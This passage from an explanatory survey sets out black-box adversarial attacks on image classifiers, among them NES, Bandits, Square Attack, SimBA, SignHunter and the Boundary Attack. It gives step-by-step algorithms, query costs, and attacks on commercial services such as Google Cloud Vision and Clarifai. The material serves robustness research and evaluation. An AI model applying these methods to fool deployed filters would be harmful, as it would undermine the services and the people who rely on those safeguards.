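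Real scores are curved, so a long step in a mostly wrong direction can lower the score. A safe step has to be shorter when the estimate is worse. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that the guaranteed progress per step is then proportional to the squared cosine, n/d. Doubling the number of directions doubles both this progress and the number of queries per step, so their limit on the total number of queries doesn't depend on n. Their proof covers smooth convex functions, which have no false peaks or valleys to get stuck in. A deep network's scores are not smooth convex functions, but the result explains why attackers can choose n fairly freely. In their tests of NES, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used 100 samples per step for ℓ∞ attacks and 10 for ℓ2.

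In theory, the number of queries also grows in proportion to d, other things being equal, but in practice it grew much less. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the NES work, needed an average of 4,910 queries for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and 24,780 on ImageNet, five times as many for images with 87 times as many values. The networks differ too, but a likely reason for the smaller increase is that a larger image gives the attacker more small changes to add up within the same ε.

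### Using what the attacker already knows

NES assumes no prior knowledge of the gradients it estimates. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry argue that it is close to the best possible method under that assumption, because it gives nearly the same estimate as least squares, a standard statistical method that is optimal here. Their theorem is weak at realistic sizes, since for 100 queries and 300,000 dimensions it allows a gap between the two methods that is larger than the quantity they are comparing. The formula from Cheng, Dong and colleagues is better evidence that the two methods give nearly the same estimate.

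The assumption is wrong for photographs, which leaves room for improvement. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry use two facts about the gradient that an attacker knows before sending any query, and call them priors.

The gradient changes slowly as the attack proceeds. In NES attacks on 1,000 images, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. An attacker who replaces the last estimate with one built only from 50 new random directions therefore wastes most of the information from earlier queries.

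Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can divide the image into square tiles and give all the pixels in a tile the same change, separately for each colour. Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduce the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500. An estimate from 50 directions then has a cosine of about 0.08 with the tiled gradient, compared with 0.014 with the full gradient when there are no tiles. Tiling loses the detail inside each tile, so the estimate's cosine with the full gradient is 0.08 multiplied by the cosine between the tiled and full gradients. Since 0.08 is about six times 0.014, tiling improves the estimate whenever the cosine between the tiled and full gradients is above one sixth. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that this cosine stays relatively high even for large tiles.

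Their attack, often called Bandits, combines the two ideas by keeping a running estimate v of the gradient. (In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only how well that action did.) Each round takes two queries:

1. Move the image a small step in the direction of v.
2. Draw a random direction u, made of tiles.
3. Query the image with a small shift along v + δu, and again with a small shift along v − δu.
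4. If the first shift gives the better score, add some of u to v. If the second does, subtract some.

Suppose the score is 3x₁ − x₂, v is (1, 1), u is (0, 1) and δ is 0.5. Shifting the image by v + δu = (1, 1.5) raises the score by 1.5, and shifting it by v − δu = (1, 0.5) raises it by 2.5. The attacker therefore lowers the second component of v, which turns v towards the true gradient, (3, −1). Because the attacker reuses v for the next image in the sequence, each step needs two queries instead of 50 or 100.

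Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the methods in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Failures, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 | Average queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
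| Bandits, earlier gradients and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

The averages understate the improvement because the better attack also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. On the images where NES succeeded, the full version of Bandits averaged 703 queries for ℓ∞ and 999 for ℓ2.

The evidence that Bandits needs fewer queries than NES is stronger than the evidence that it fails less often. On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, Bandits failed in 17.2% of ℓ2 attacks and NES in 11.6%. Cheng, Dong and colleagues later ran both attacks on 1,000 images with an ℓ2 limit of about 16. Bandits again needed far fewer queries, for example 278 instead of 1,081 on VGG-16, but it failed more often than NES on two of the three networks.

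Cheng, Dong and colleagues added the gradient of a substitute as a further prior, so theirs is one of the hybrid attacks that Suya and colleagues describe. They first use a few queries to estimate how well the substitute's gradient matches the classifier's. The closer the match, the more they tilt the random directions towards the substitute's gradient. This lowered the average number of queries on Inception-v3 from 1,309 to 745, or from 910 to 649 when they also used tiles. The substitute helped most at the beginning of an attack and less as the image changed. Researchers have since used such priors in label-only attacks, for example in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025).

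### When the classifier returns only its top score

When the classifier's answer would not include the target class's score, Ilyas and colleagues start from an image of that class (see the first section). The difficulty is bringing this image close to the original while keeping the target label throughout.

They do this by shrinking the limit on the ℓ∞ distance from the original. Suppose the original is the cat photograph and the target is "dog", and one pixel value is 0.20 in the cat photograph and 0.90 in the dog photograph. The attack starts with a limit of 0.5, so clipping lowers the dog photograph's value to 0.70. At a limit of 0.3 the value can be at most 0.50, and at the final limit of 0.05 it can be at most 0.25, by which point the picture looks like the cat.

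Between reductions, the attacker uses NES to raise the dog score so that the limit can be reduced again without losing the "dog" label. The limit normally falls by 0.001 at a time. If a step would lose the label, the attacker tries a shorter step. If even a very short one fails, they restore the previous limit and halve the size of the reduction. The attack ends when the limit has reached 0.05 and "dog" is still the top label. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 reductions, which is one reason this attack needs more queries than an attack with access to all the scores.

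### Turning labels into a score

When the classifier returns only labels, the attacker has no score to raise, so Ilyas and colleagues construct one. They make 50 copies of the current image, add different random noise to each and count how many still get the target label. If the target is "dog" and 35 of the 50 copies get that label, the stand-in score is 0.70. If a slight change to the image brings the count to 41, the score rises to 0.82, which suggests the change moved the image further into the "dog" region. The attacker then applies NES to this score and shrinks the limit as before.

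The noise changes each pixel value by at most 0.001, so the score is informative only when the image is very close to the decision boundary. Further inside the "dog" region, all 50 copies get the label and the score stays at 1. Shrinking the limit helps because it keeps pushing the image back towards the boundary. Even near the boundary, when about half the copies get the label, repeating the count with new noise typically shifts the score by about 0.07, and NES has to detect the effect of tiny changes despite this variation.

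When the classifier returns a ranked list, the attacker can similarly average the target's position in the list over the noisy copies, which uses more of the answer than a simple count does.

Each NES estimate needs the score at 50 points, and each score now takes 50 queries, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. This accounts for almost all of the extra queries in the results.

### What each kind of answer costs

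Ilyas and colleagues tested all three versions as targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with randomly chosen target classes and ε = 0.05.

| What the classifier returns | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only attack needed so many queries that it was tested on only 100 images. With so few images, its measured success rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 83% and 94%, so it may be no less reliable than the attack that uses the top score. The difference in queries is much too large to be chance. Without the top score, the median number of queries is 54 times as large, close to the factor of 50 that the noisy copies add, so the two attacks make roughly the same number of NES estimates, about 1,000 each.

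Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for Clarifai's image filter. At that rate, the median query counts would cost about $28, $119 and $6,480 per image. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries because they use the decision boundary directly instead of building a score from noise.

The 2017 version reports the same success rate of 99.2% with all scores, but an average of 24,780 queries. If this average and the median come from the same run, as seems likely, a minority of images took many times the median number of queries. Making images that withstand rotation took far more. In the same version, the researchers made ten images that usually kept the target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. They had to raise the score averaged over random rotations, which took 3.78 million queries per image even with ε increased to 0.1.

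Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation methods such as ZOO. The published figures are consistent with this, since the 3.9 million queries for the bagel are about 340 times the NES median. But the bagel was a single image chosen for its difficulty. The two attacks also have different goals: ZOO looks for the smallest ℓ2 distance, while NES stops at the first success within an ℓ∞ limit. Ilyas and colleagues cite this mismatch as a reason for not comparing them directly.

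### The Google Cloud Vision experiment of 2018

In the Inception-v3 tests, the researchers ran the classifier themselves and hid part of its output. They also tried the top-score method on Google Cloud Vision, whose inner workings they could not see. The service returned at most ten labels per image, each with a confidence score, and Google had not published a complete list of possible labels.

The original image was a photograph of skiers, which the service labeled "skiing" and "ski", among other things. The target label was "dog", which was not on the list. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and moved toward the photograph of the skiers. The resulting image looked like the skiers to a person, but its top label was "dog", with 91% confidence. The next labels were "dog like mammal" at 87%, "snow" at 84% and "arctic" at 70%, so the attack had put the target first without removing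 everything the service recognized in the original scene. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.1, which is twice the limit in the Inception-v3 tests and about 26 steps on the 0–255 scale of an image file.

The 2018 paper shows only this image. The 2017 version also includes an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle, again with a limit of 0.1. The service gave the photograph several overlapping labels, such as "weapon" and "firearm", so the researchers had to decide what would count as an error. Replacing one of these labels with another would not have been enough. They therefore lowered the highest score among all labels similar in meaning to "gun" until the original class no longer appeared in the answer.

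Neither version gives a success rate or a number of queries for Cloud Vision. The experiment shows only that a targeted attack on the service was possible at the time for at least one photograph, despite the incomplete scores and the unknown list of labels. It doesn't show whether the attack would work today. A provider can make these attacks harder by adding noise to the scores, which hides the small differences that NES measures.

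## Trying random changes and keeping those that lower the score: Square Attack

An attacker who receives scores doesn't need to estimate the gradient. They can change the image at random, send it to the classifier, and keep the change only if the correct class's score has fallen relative to the scores of other classes. Otherwise they undo it and try another. This method, called random search, dates from 1963. Its best-known version, Square Attack, needed about a fifth as many queries as Bandits on Inception-v3.

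### One direction at a time: SimBA

The simplest attack of this kind is SimBA, which *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) implements in fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed list, such as "the red value of this pixel", and adds a step of 0.2 in that direction. If the score of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the step. If not, they subtract 0.2 instead, and if that doesn't lower the score either, they drop the direction and pick another. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

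The directions are all perpendicular and the attacker uses each only once, so by Pythagoras' theorem the ℓ2 distance from the original image is the step size times the square root of the number of steps kept. A hundred steps of 0.2 give a distance of 2, and 400 give a distance of 4. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps at the same distance.

Changing single pixel values is an inefficient way to lower the score. When Guo and colleagues tried random directions on a photograph, adding or subtracting a pixel step lowered the score in only 73% of cases, compared with 98% for smooth wave patterns spread over the whole image. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the pixel version took a median of 944 queries and the wave version 582. However, the attacker uses mainly the coarsest waves, and these can't produce an adversarial example for some images. In targeted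 attacks, the wave version had still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, and they reported a success rate, which the NES experiment lacks. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the service's top three labels for a photograph. They succeeded on close to 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at the time.

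SimBA makes only a small change at each step and can't undo a bad one, because no later step moves in an overlapping direction. Square Attack makes large changes and can overwrite earlier ones.

### The algorithm

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give one version for each distance. The ℓ∞ version is the simpler one. It works within a fixed limit ε and goes as follows:

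1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colours by +ε or −ε, chosen at random. Send the result and note its margin.
2. Choose a random position for a square whose side comes from a fixed schedule.
3. For each colour, draw one sign, and set the whole square to the original values plus ε or minus ε accordingly.
4. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and send the image.
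5. If the margin is higher than the best so far, keep the square. Otherwise restore what was there before.
6. Stop when the margin is positive or the query budget runs out. If neither has happened, go back to step 2.

The squares may overlap, so a later square can reverse part of an earlier one. No value moves more than ε from the original, however many squares the attacker keeps.

The schedule sets the share of the image that a square covers. It starts at 5% and halves eight times over 10,000 queries. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, this gives the following sides:

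| Queries so far | Side of the square, in pixels |
|---|---|
| up to 10 | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 3 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the shrinking squares by analogy with gradient methods, which also take smaller steps as they approach a solution. A large square changes the margin a lot, which is useful early on, but later most large squares would overwrite changes that already work. The exact schedule seems to matter little. With initial squares covering anywhere from 1.25% to 40% of the image, the attack succeeded on every test image for ResNet-50, with an average below 140 queries. This helps an attacker who is charged for every query and can't afford to tune the attack.

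### Three proposals

Suppose the stripes have changed the scores of the cat photograph to cat 0.52 and lynx 0.21, a margin of −0.31. The attacker then tries three squares:

| Proposal | Cat | Lynx | Margin | Best margin before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First square | 0.54 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.31 | Refuse |
| Second square | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.22 | −0.31 | Keep |
| Third square | 0.46 | 0.22 | −0.24 | −0.22 | Refuse |

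The third square lowers the cat score, so SimBA would have kept it. Square Attack discards it because the lynx score falls even more, which moves the photograph further from being misclassified.

Every query gives the attacker a comparison they can act on at once, whereas NES spends 50 or 100 queries before each step.

### Why every change goes to the limit

In the linear model from the first section, the largest effect within the limit always comes from changing each value by either +ε or −ε. Deep networks are not linear, but Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful ℓ∞ perturbations to them also usually have nearly all their values at the limit. The attacker then only has to choose a sign for each value.

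Going to the limit also makes the effect of a proposal easy to see. With ε = 0.05, reversing the sign of a change moves a pixel value by 0.1, while NES measures slopes with shifts of around 0.001. Because every image the attacker sends uses the full allowed distance, any query can succeed, including the first.

The ℓ2 version needs a different kind of proposal because its distance limit applies to all the changes combined. The attacker picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed distance to strengthen the perturbation in the other. If the two perturbations have lengths 0.3 and 0.4 and don't overlap, the remaining one can grow to 0.5, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5².

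### Why squares

Most image classifiers begin with small filters that slide across the picture. A 3 × 3 filter computes a weighted sum of nine neighbouring pixels at each position. Changing all nine can move that sum more than changing one or two, so the attacker tries to cover as many complete filter positions as possible. With 36 pixels to change, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 complete positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14 and a 3 × 12 rectangle covers 10. Pixels scattered across the image usually cover none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the shape closest to one, always covers the most positions.

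Using one sign per colour helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which Bandits also exploits. If the gradient is the same throughout a 50 × 50 square, 2,500 changes with the same sign have 2,500 times the effect of one. If the signs were random and independent, the changes would mostly cancel, typically leaving about 50 times the effect of one.

Both arguments are heuristics. The first concerns only a network's first layer, and the second fails where the gradient alternates from pixel to pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges, but the proof covers a variant with independent signs, not the attack they recommend. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed one design choice at a time. Every version of the attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images they tested against ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05.

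| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

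Keeping the changed pixels together matters most. The exact shape matters less, since rectangles with random proportions needed only about a quarter more queries than squares. The variant with the convergence proof (third row) took twice as many queries as the final attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues have no comparable argument for the stripes, which they chose because they found convolutional networks especially sensitive to such patterns.

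### Flipping signs from coarse to fine: SignHunter

SignHunter also tries changes of the maximum allowed size and keeps those that help, but it works through the image in a fixed order. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) treats the attack as a search for the correct sign of the change to each pixel value. The attacker starts with an arbitrary set of signs and reverses them all, then reverses each half in turn, each quarter and so on, undoing any reversal that makes the result worse.

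Suppose eight pixel values have equally large gradients, and their correct signs are + + + + − − − −. The attacker begins with eight plus signs, of which four are right. Reversing all of them still leaves four right, so the attacker keeps the change because the result is no worse. Reversing the first half then makes all eight correct, after three queries in total. Testing the signs one at a time would have taken nine. The reduction in queries depends on correct signs coming in blocks, and this example was chosen to suit the method.

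A complete search takes about two queries per pixel value, as many as measuring a full gradient by finite differences. If the score is close to linear over the distance ε, a complete search does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method with full access to the model. With a budget of 10,000 queries on Inception-v3, the attacker gets down to blocks of about 65 values, which is usually enough in practice. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked an ImageNet network trained to resist examples from substitute models, with ε = 0.0625. The network misclassified 27% of unaltered images and 33% of the examples transferred from a substitute. SignHunter raised the network's error rate to 41% after 20 queries and 91% after 1,000.

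The blocks in SignHunter have fixed positions, while Square Attack can place a square anywhere and so can match whatever region of the picture matters. (A label-only attack described later, RayS, also flips signs in blocks.)

### Results on ImageNet

In 2019, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted versions of the attacks on three ordinary ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the results for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in that order. The query counts include only successful attacks.

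| Attack | Limit | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | ℓ∞ 0.05 | 3.4%, 1.4%, 2.0% | 957, 727, 394 | 218, 136, 36 |
| SignHunter | ℓ∞ 0.05 | 1.0%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 471, 129, 95 | 95, 39, 43 |
| Square Attack | ℓ∞ 0.05 | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 197, 73, 31 | 24, 11, 1 |
| Bandits | ℓ2 5 | 9.8%, 6.8%, 10.2% | 1,486, 939, 511 | 660, 392, 196 |
| SimBA, wave version | ℓ2 5 | 35.5%, 12.7%, 7.9% | 651, 582, 452 | 564, 467, 360 |
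| Square Attack | ℓ2 5 | 7.1%, 0.7%, 0.8% | 1,100, 616, 377 | 385, 170, 109 |

The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone were enough to fool the network on at least half the images. This result reflects the network's vulnerability to stripes as much as the strength of the attack.

On the Inception-v3 images where all three ℓ2 attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. SimBA's average in the ℓ2 rows is lower than Square Attack's, but it leaves out the images on which SimBA failed, which were more than a third of the total. SimBA is also at some disadvantage here, because it has no built-in distance limit and the researchers counted any result beyond a distance of 5 as a failure.

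The Bandits figures are better than the published ones in the previous section because Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected an error in the published code. The code had selected the test images without first converting them to the form the network expects. The correction lowered the failure rate for ℓ2 attacks on VGG-16 from 17.2% to 10.2%. The error may therefore explain the earlier finding that Bandits fails more often in these attacks than NES, which had a failure rate of 11.6%, although they did not run NES again.

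In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) still use Square Attack as one of the strongest score-based attacks to test their defence, which falsifies the scores that such attacks compare.

### A check on misleading gradients: AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defences have full access to the model, so they usually run PGD with the true gradient rather than a black-box attack. But the gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues ran into can make PGD fail, so the model looks robust when it isn't.

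*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that when a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In one CIFAR-10 defence, this happened to the gradient for nearly every pixel value. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, restored the gradient and made PGD far more effective.

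Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD, and the third, FAB, is another white-box method. The fourth is Square Attack, run once with 5,000 queries. It doesn't use the local gradient, and its large changes can reach a nearby decision boundary even if the scores near the image are flat or misleading.

There is good evidence that Square Attack can find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ℓ2 perturbations of length 2.5 to attack a digit classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. PGD, which follows gradients, left 69.2% of the images correctly classified after one run and 36.0% after 100 runs from different starting points. One run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Black-box access alone doesn't explain this, since three other black-box attacks left far more images correctly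 classified. Bandits left 32.4%, SimBA 75.8% and SignHunter 94.9%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found all but two less robust than originally reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. AutoAttack has since become standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack to assess more than 120 defences.

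### Searching inside an image generator

All the attacks so far add a pattern to the pixels and rely on a small ε to keep it hard to see. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the limit on pixel changes and uses Stable Diffusion to keep the picture natural. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a latent, a compact grid of numbers that it decodes into pixels at the end.

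The attacker runs the last five of 20 steps backwards to turn the photograph into a partly noisy latent, then runs them forwards again. Before the first forward step and after each of the five, a score-based attack changes each value in the latent by at most 0.1, using the classifier's scores for the decoded image. The remaining steps tend to turn these changes into plausible image content. The attack makes up to 120 queries at each of these six points, or at most 720 queries per image.

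Chen, Cheng and colleagues moved six attacks into the latent in this way and tested them on 1,000 images and eleven classifiers. On average, the classifiers labeled 89.4% of the unaltered images correctly. The table shows how many they still labeled correctly under attack. ZO-signSGD is closely related to NES but compares each shifted image with the unshifted one.

| Attack on the latent | Accuracy left, up to 360 queries | Accuracy left, up to 720 queries |
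|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Square Attack was the best of the earlier attacks on pixels but comes fifth here. Chen, Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the whole latent works better than changing part of it when few queries are available. Another reason may be that the classifier's filters never operate on the latent itself, so the argument for using squares no longer applies directly.

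They also tried steering the generator in two ways. The first pulls the image towards the classifier's current second choice at each denoising step, using one extra query per step. This lowered the classifier's accuracy under ZO-signSGD from 12.1% to 6.1%, but raised FID, a measure of how far a set of images differs statistically from real ones, from 59.6 to 67.4. The unaltered photographs had an FID of 57.8. The second searches for a small change to the text prompt's numerical encoding. It raised FID by at most 0.7 but took up to 61 extra queries per step.

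The best competing method built its examples on substitute models and left 17.7% accuracy with an FID of 72.0. The new attack has an advantage in this comparison because it can query the classifier it is trying to fool. Using the generator also doesn't save queries. On ResNet-50, ZO-signSGD applied to the latent left 10.3% accuracy with up to 720 queries per image, while the original Square Attack had fooled a network of the same type on every test image with an average of 73 queries. The attacker gets a more natural-looking picture, but no guarantee that its pixels stay close to the original.

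## Walking along the decision boundary with labels alone: Boundary Attack

Square Attack keeps a random change only if the scores improve, so it can't work when the classifier returns just a class name. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues also tries random changes, but it starts from an image that already has a wrong label and needs only to check that the label stays wrong. Unlike earlier attacks, which began at the original image and moved away from it, the Boundary Attack starts far from the original and moves closer, and the attacker can stop once the image looks similar enough.

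### One step of the walk

Suppose the original is the cat photograph and the attacker wants the label "dog". The current image has that label, lies next to the decision boundary and is 20 units of ℓ2 distance from the cat photograph. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution, and scale the resulting pattern to a length of 2, a tenth of the current distance.
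2. Add the pattern to the image, then correct the result so that it is again exactly 20 units from the original. This is the sideways move.
3. Send the image. If the label is no longer "dog", discard the move and go back to step 1.
4. Move the image 2% of the way towards the original, which reduces the distance to 19.6.
5. Send the image again. If the label is still "dog", this becomes the current image. Otherwise, discard both moves and start again.

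The correction in step 2 is small because a random pattern is almost perpendicular to the line between the two images. Adding the pattern increases the distance only from 20 to √(20² + 2²), or about 20.1.

The attacker needs the sideways move because the boundary lies between the current image and the cat photograph, so moving straight towards the photograph would soon cross it. By moving sideways, the attacker looks for a place where the "dog" region reaches closer to the photograph.

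The length of each move is a percentage of the current distance, so both moves get shorter as the image approaches the original. After 100 accepted inward moves of 2%, the distance is 20 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. This takes at least 200 queries. If only half of the sideways moves and a quarter of the inward moves succeed, each accepted inward move takes eight sideways queries and four inward ones, for a total of 1,200 queries.

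### How the step sizes adapt

The attacker adjusts each of the two step sizes separately, based on the share of recent moves of that type that succeeded. Short random sideways steps from a flat boundary succeed 50% of the time, so the attacker compares the sideways success rate with that figure. If 14 of the last 30 sideways moves kept the label, the boundary is nearly flat over that distance and the attacker can try longer steps. If only 6 did, the boundary probably curves around the image, so a long step leaves the "dog" region in most directions, and the attacker shortens the step.

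The inward move has to shrink for a different reason. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is 0.12 units from the original. When the image is 20 units from the original, a sideways move of 2 units in a helpful direction typically takes it about 2/√150,528, or 0.005 units, away from the boundary. An inward move of 2% then brings it back by 2% of 0.12, or 0.0024 units, so the image keeps its label. At a distance of 2.7 units, the sideways move is only 0.27 units long and takes the image about 0.0007 units from the boundary, but an inward move of 2% still brings it back by 0.0024, so the attacker has to reduce the inward move to less than 0.6%. The 100 moves of 2% in the example are therefore a best case. Brendel and colleagues consider the attack finished when the inward step has shrunk almost to zero.

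### How close it gets

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which takes thousands of gradient steps to find a nearby misclassified image. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The table shows the median squared ℓ2 distance in untargeted attacks, divided by the number of pixel values. Smaller values are better, and each column has its own unit.

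| Attack | MNIST (10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Using only labels, the Boundary Attack came close to matching attacks that have full access to the network. It beat FGSM on all five networks, Carlini-Wagner on four and DeepFool on two. On the ImageNet networks, its median distance was 12% to 24% larger than DeepFool's. The wins over Carlini-Wagner are less convincing because that attack ran with default settings and also lost to the simpler DeepFool on four networks. In targeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's distances were 5% to 32% larger than Carlini-Wagner's.

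The starting image seems to matter little. In ten runs on the same photograph, the attack always ended at one of two perturbations, which were about equally small.

On ResNet-50, the median result corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.12, or a typical change of 0.0003 per pixel value. That is less than a tenth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, so saving the image as one would probably erase most of the perturbation.

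### What the last improvements cost

Reaching these distances on ResNet-50 took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, which would cost about $2,900 at the Clarifai price quoted earlier. DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and computed 37 gradients.

An attacker who only wants a perturbation that is hard to see can stop much sooner. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, set the threshold for this at an ℓ2 distance of 12.27, which is a typical change of about 8 of the 255 levels per pixel value. In their untargeted tests on a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack reached that distance after a median of 4,020 queries. Nearly all of the 1.2 million queries therefore go into shrinking a perturbation that is already hard to see.

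A targeted attack also produces a convincing image long before it converges. Brendel and colleagues show an attack that starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moves towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people see only the cat, while the network still returns "Dalmatian".

### Why hidden gradients don't stop it

Label-only attacks are immune to gradient masking, which Papernot and colleagues encountered in an adversarially trained classifier. Defenders can cause gradient masking unintentionally, as happened with defensive distillation, a defence from 2016.

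The defence uses a temperature T, a number by which the network divides its raw outputs before converting them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then deploys the second network with T set to 1.

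Suppose T was 100 during training, and for some image the second network's raw outputs are 300 for the correct class and 100 for the only other class. Dividing by T gives 3 and 1, which become probabilities of 88% and 12%. Once trained, the network uses 300 and 100 directly, and the wrong class gets a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer rounds this to zero. The gradient of the usual loss also becomes zero, as in the CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein examined, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the image. The scores don't help either, because a small change to the image leaves them at exactly 100% and 0%.

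The defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but it did so by rescaling the outputs, which doesn't move the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner brought the success rate back to almost 100% by using the gradient of the raw outputs instead of the probabilities.

The Boundary Attack needs no such repair because it never uses a gradient or a score. Brendel and colleagues ran it on distilled versions of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The table uses the same measure and units as before.

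| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | fails | 25 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 13 |

With distillation, the distance rose by 8% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues describe the perturbations as fairly similar in size and conclude that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness. The CIFAR-10 network may have gained a little robustness, but far less than FGSM's failure suggests.

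Many other defences had the same weakness. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, credits Athalye and colleagues with showing in 2018 that a large share of the leading defences worked only by hiding gradients. A label-only attack is a useful check for hidden gradients, though a defence that really moves the boundary further away will make the attack harder too.

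### Brands and celebrities on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models that Clarifai offered online, one that recognized more than 500 brands and another that recognized more than 10,000 celebrities. The service returned confidence scores for the names it found, but the attack used only the top name. The researchers cropped photographs with a clearly visible logo or face to a square and reduced them to 100 × 100 pixels. The attack succeeded if Clarifai returned a different name or none.

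These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For some images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the squared distance per pixel value was around 10⁻⁷, as in the ImageNet tests. For most, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or a typical change of 8 to 25 levels out of 255. The researchers say most of the altered images were still nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but noticed slight noise in some, as one would expect at the upper end of that range.

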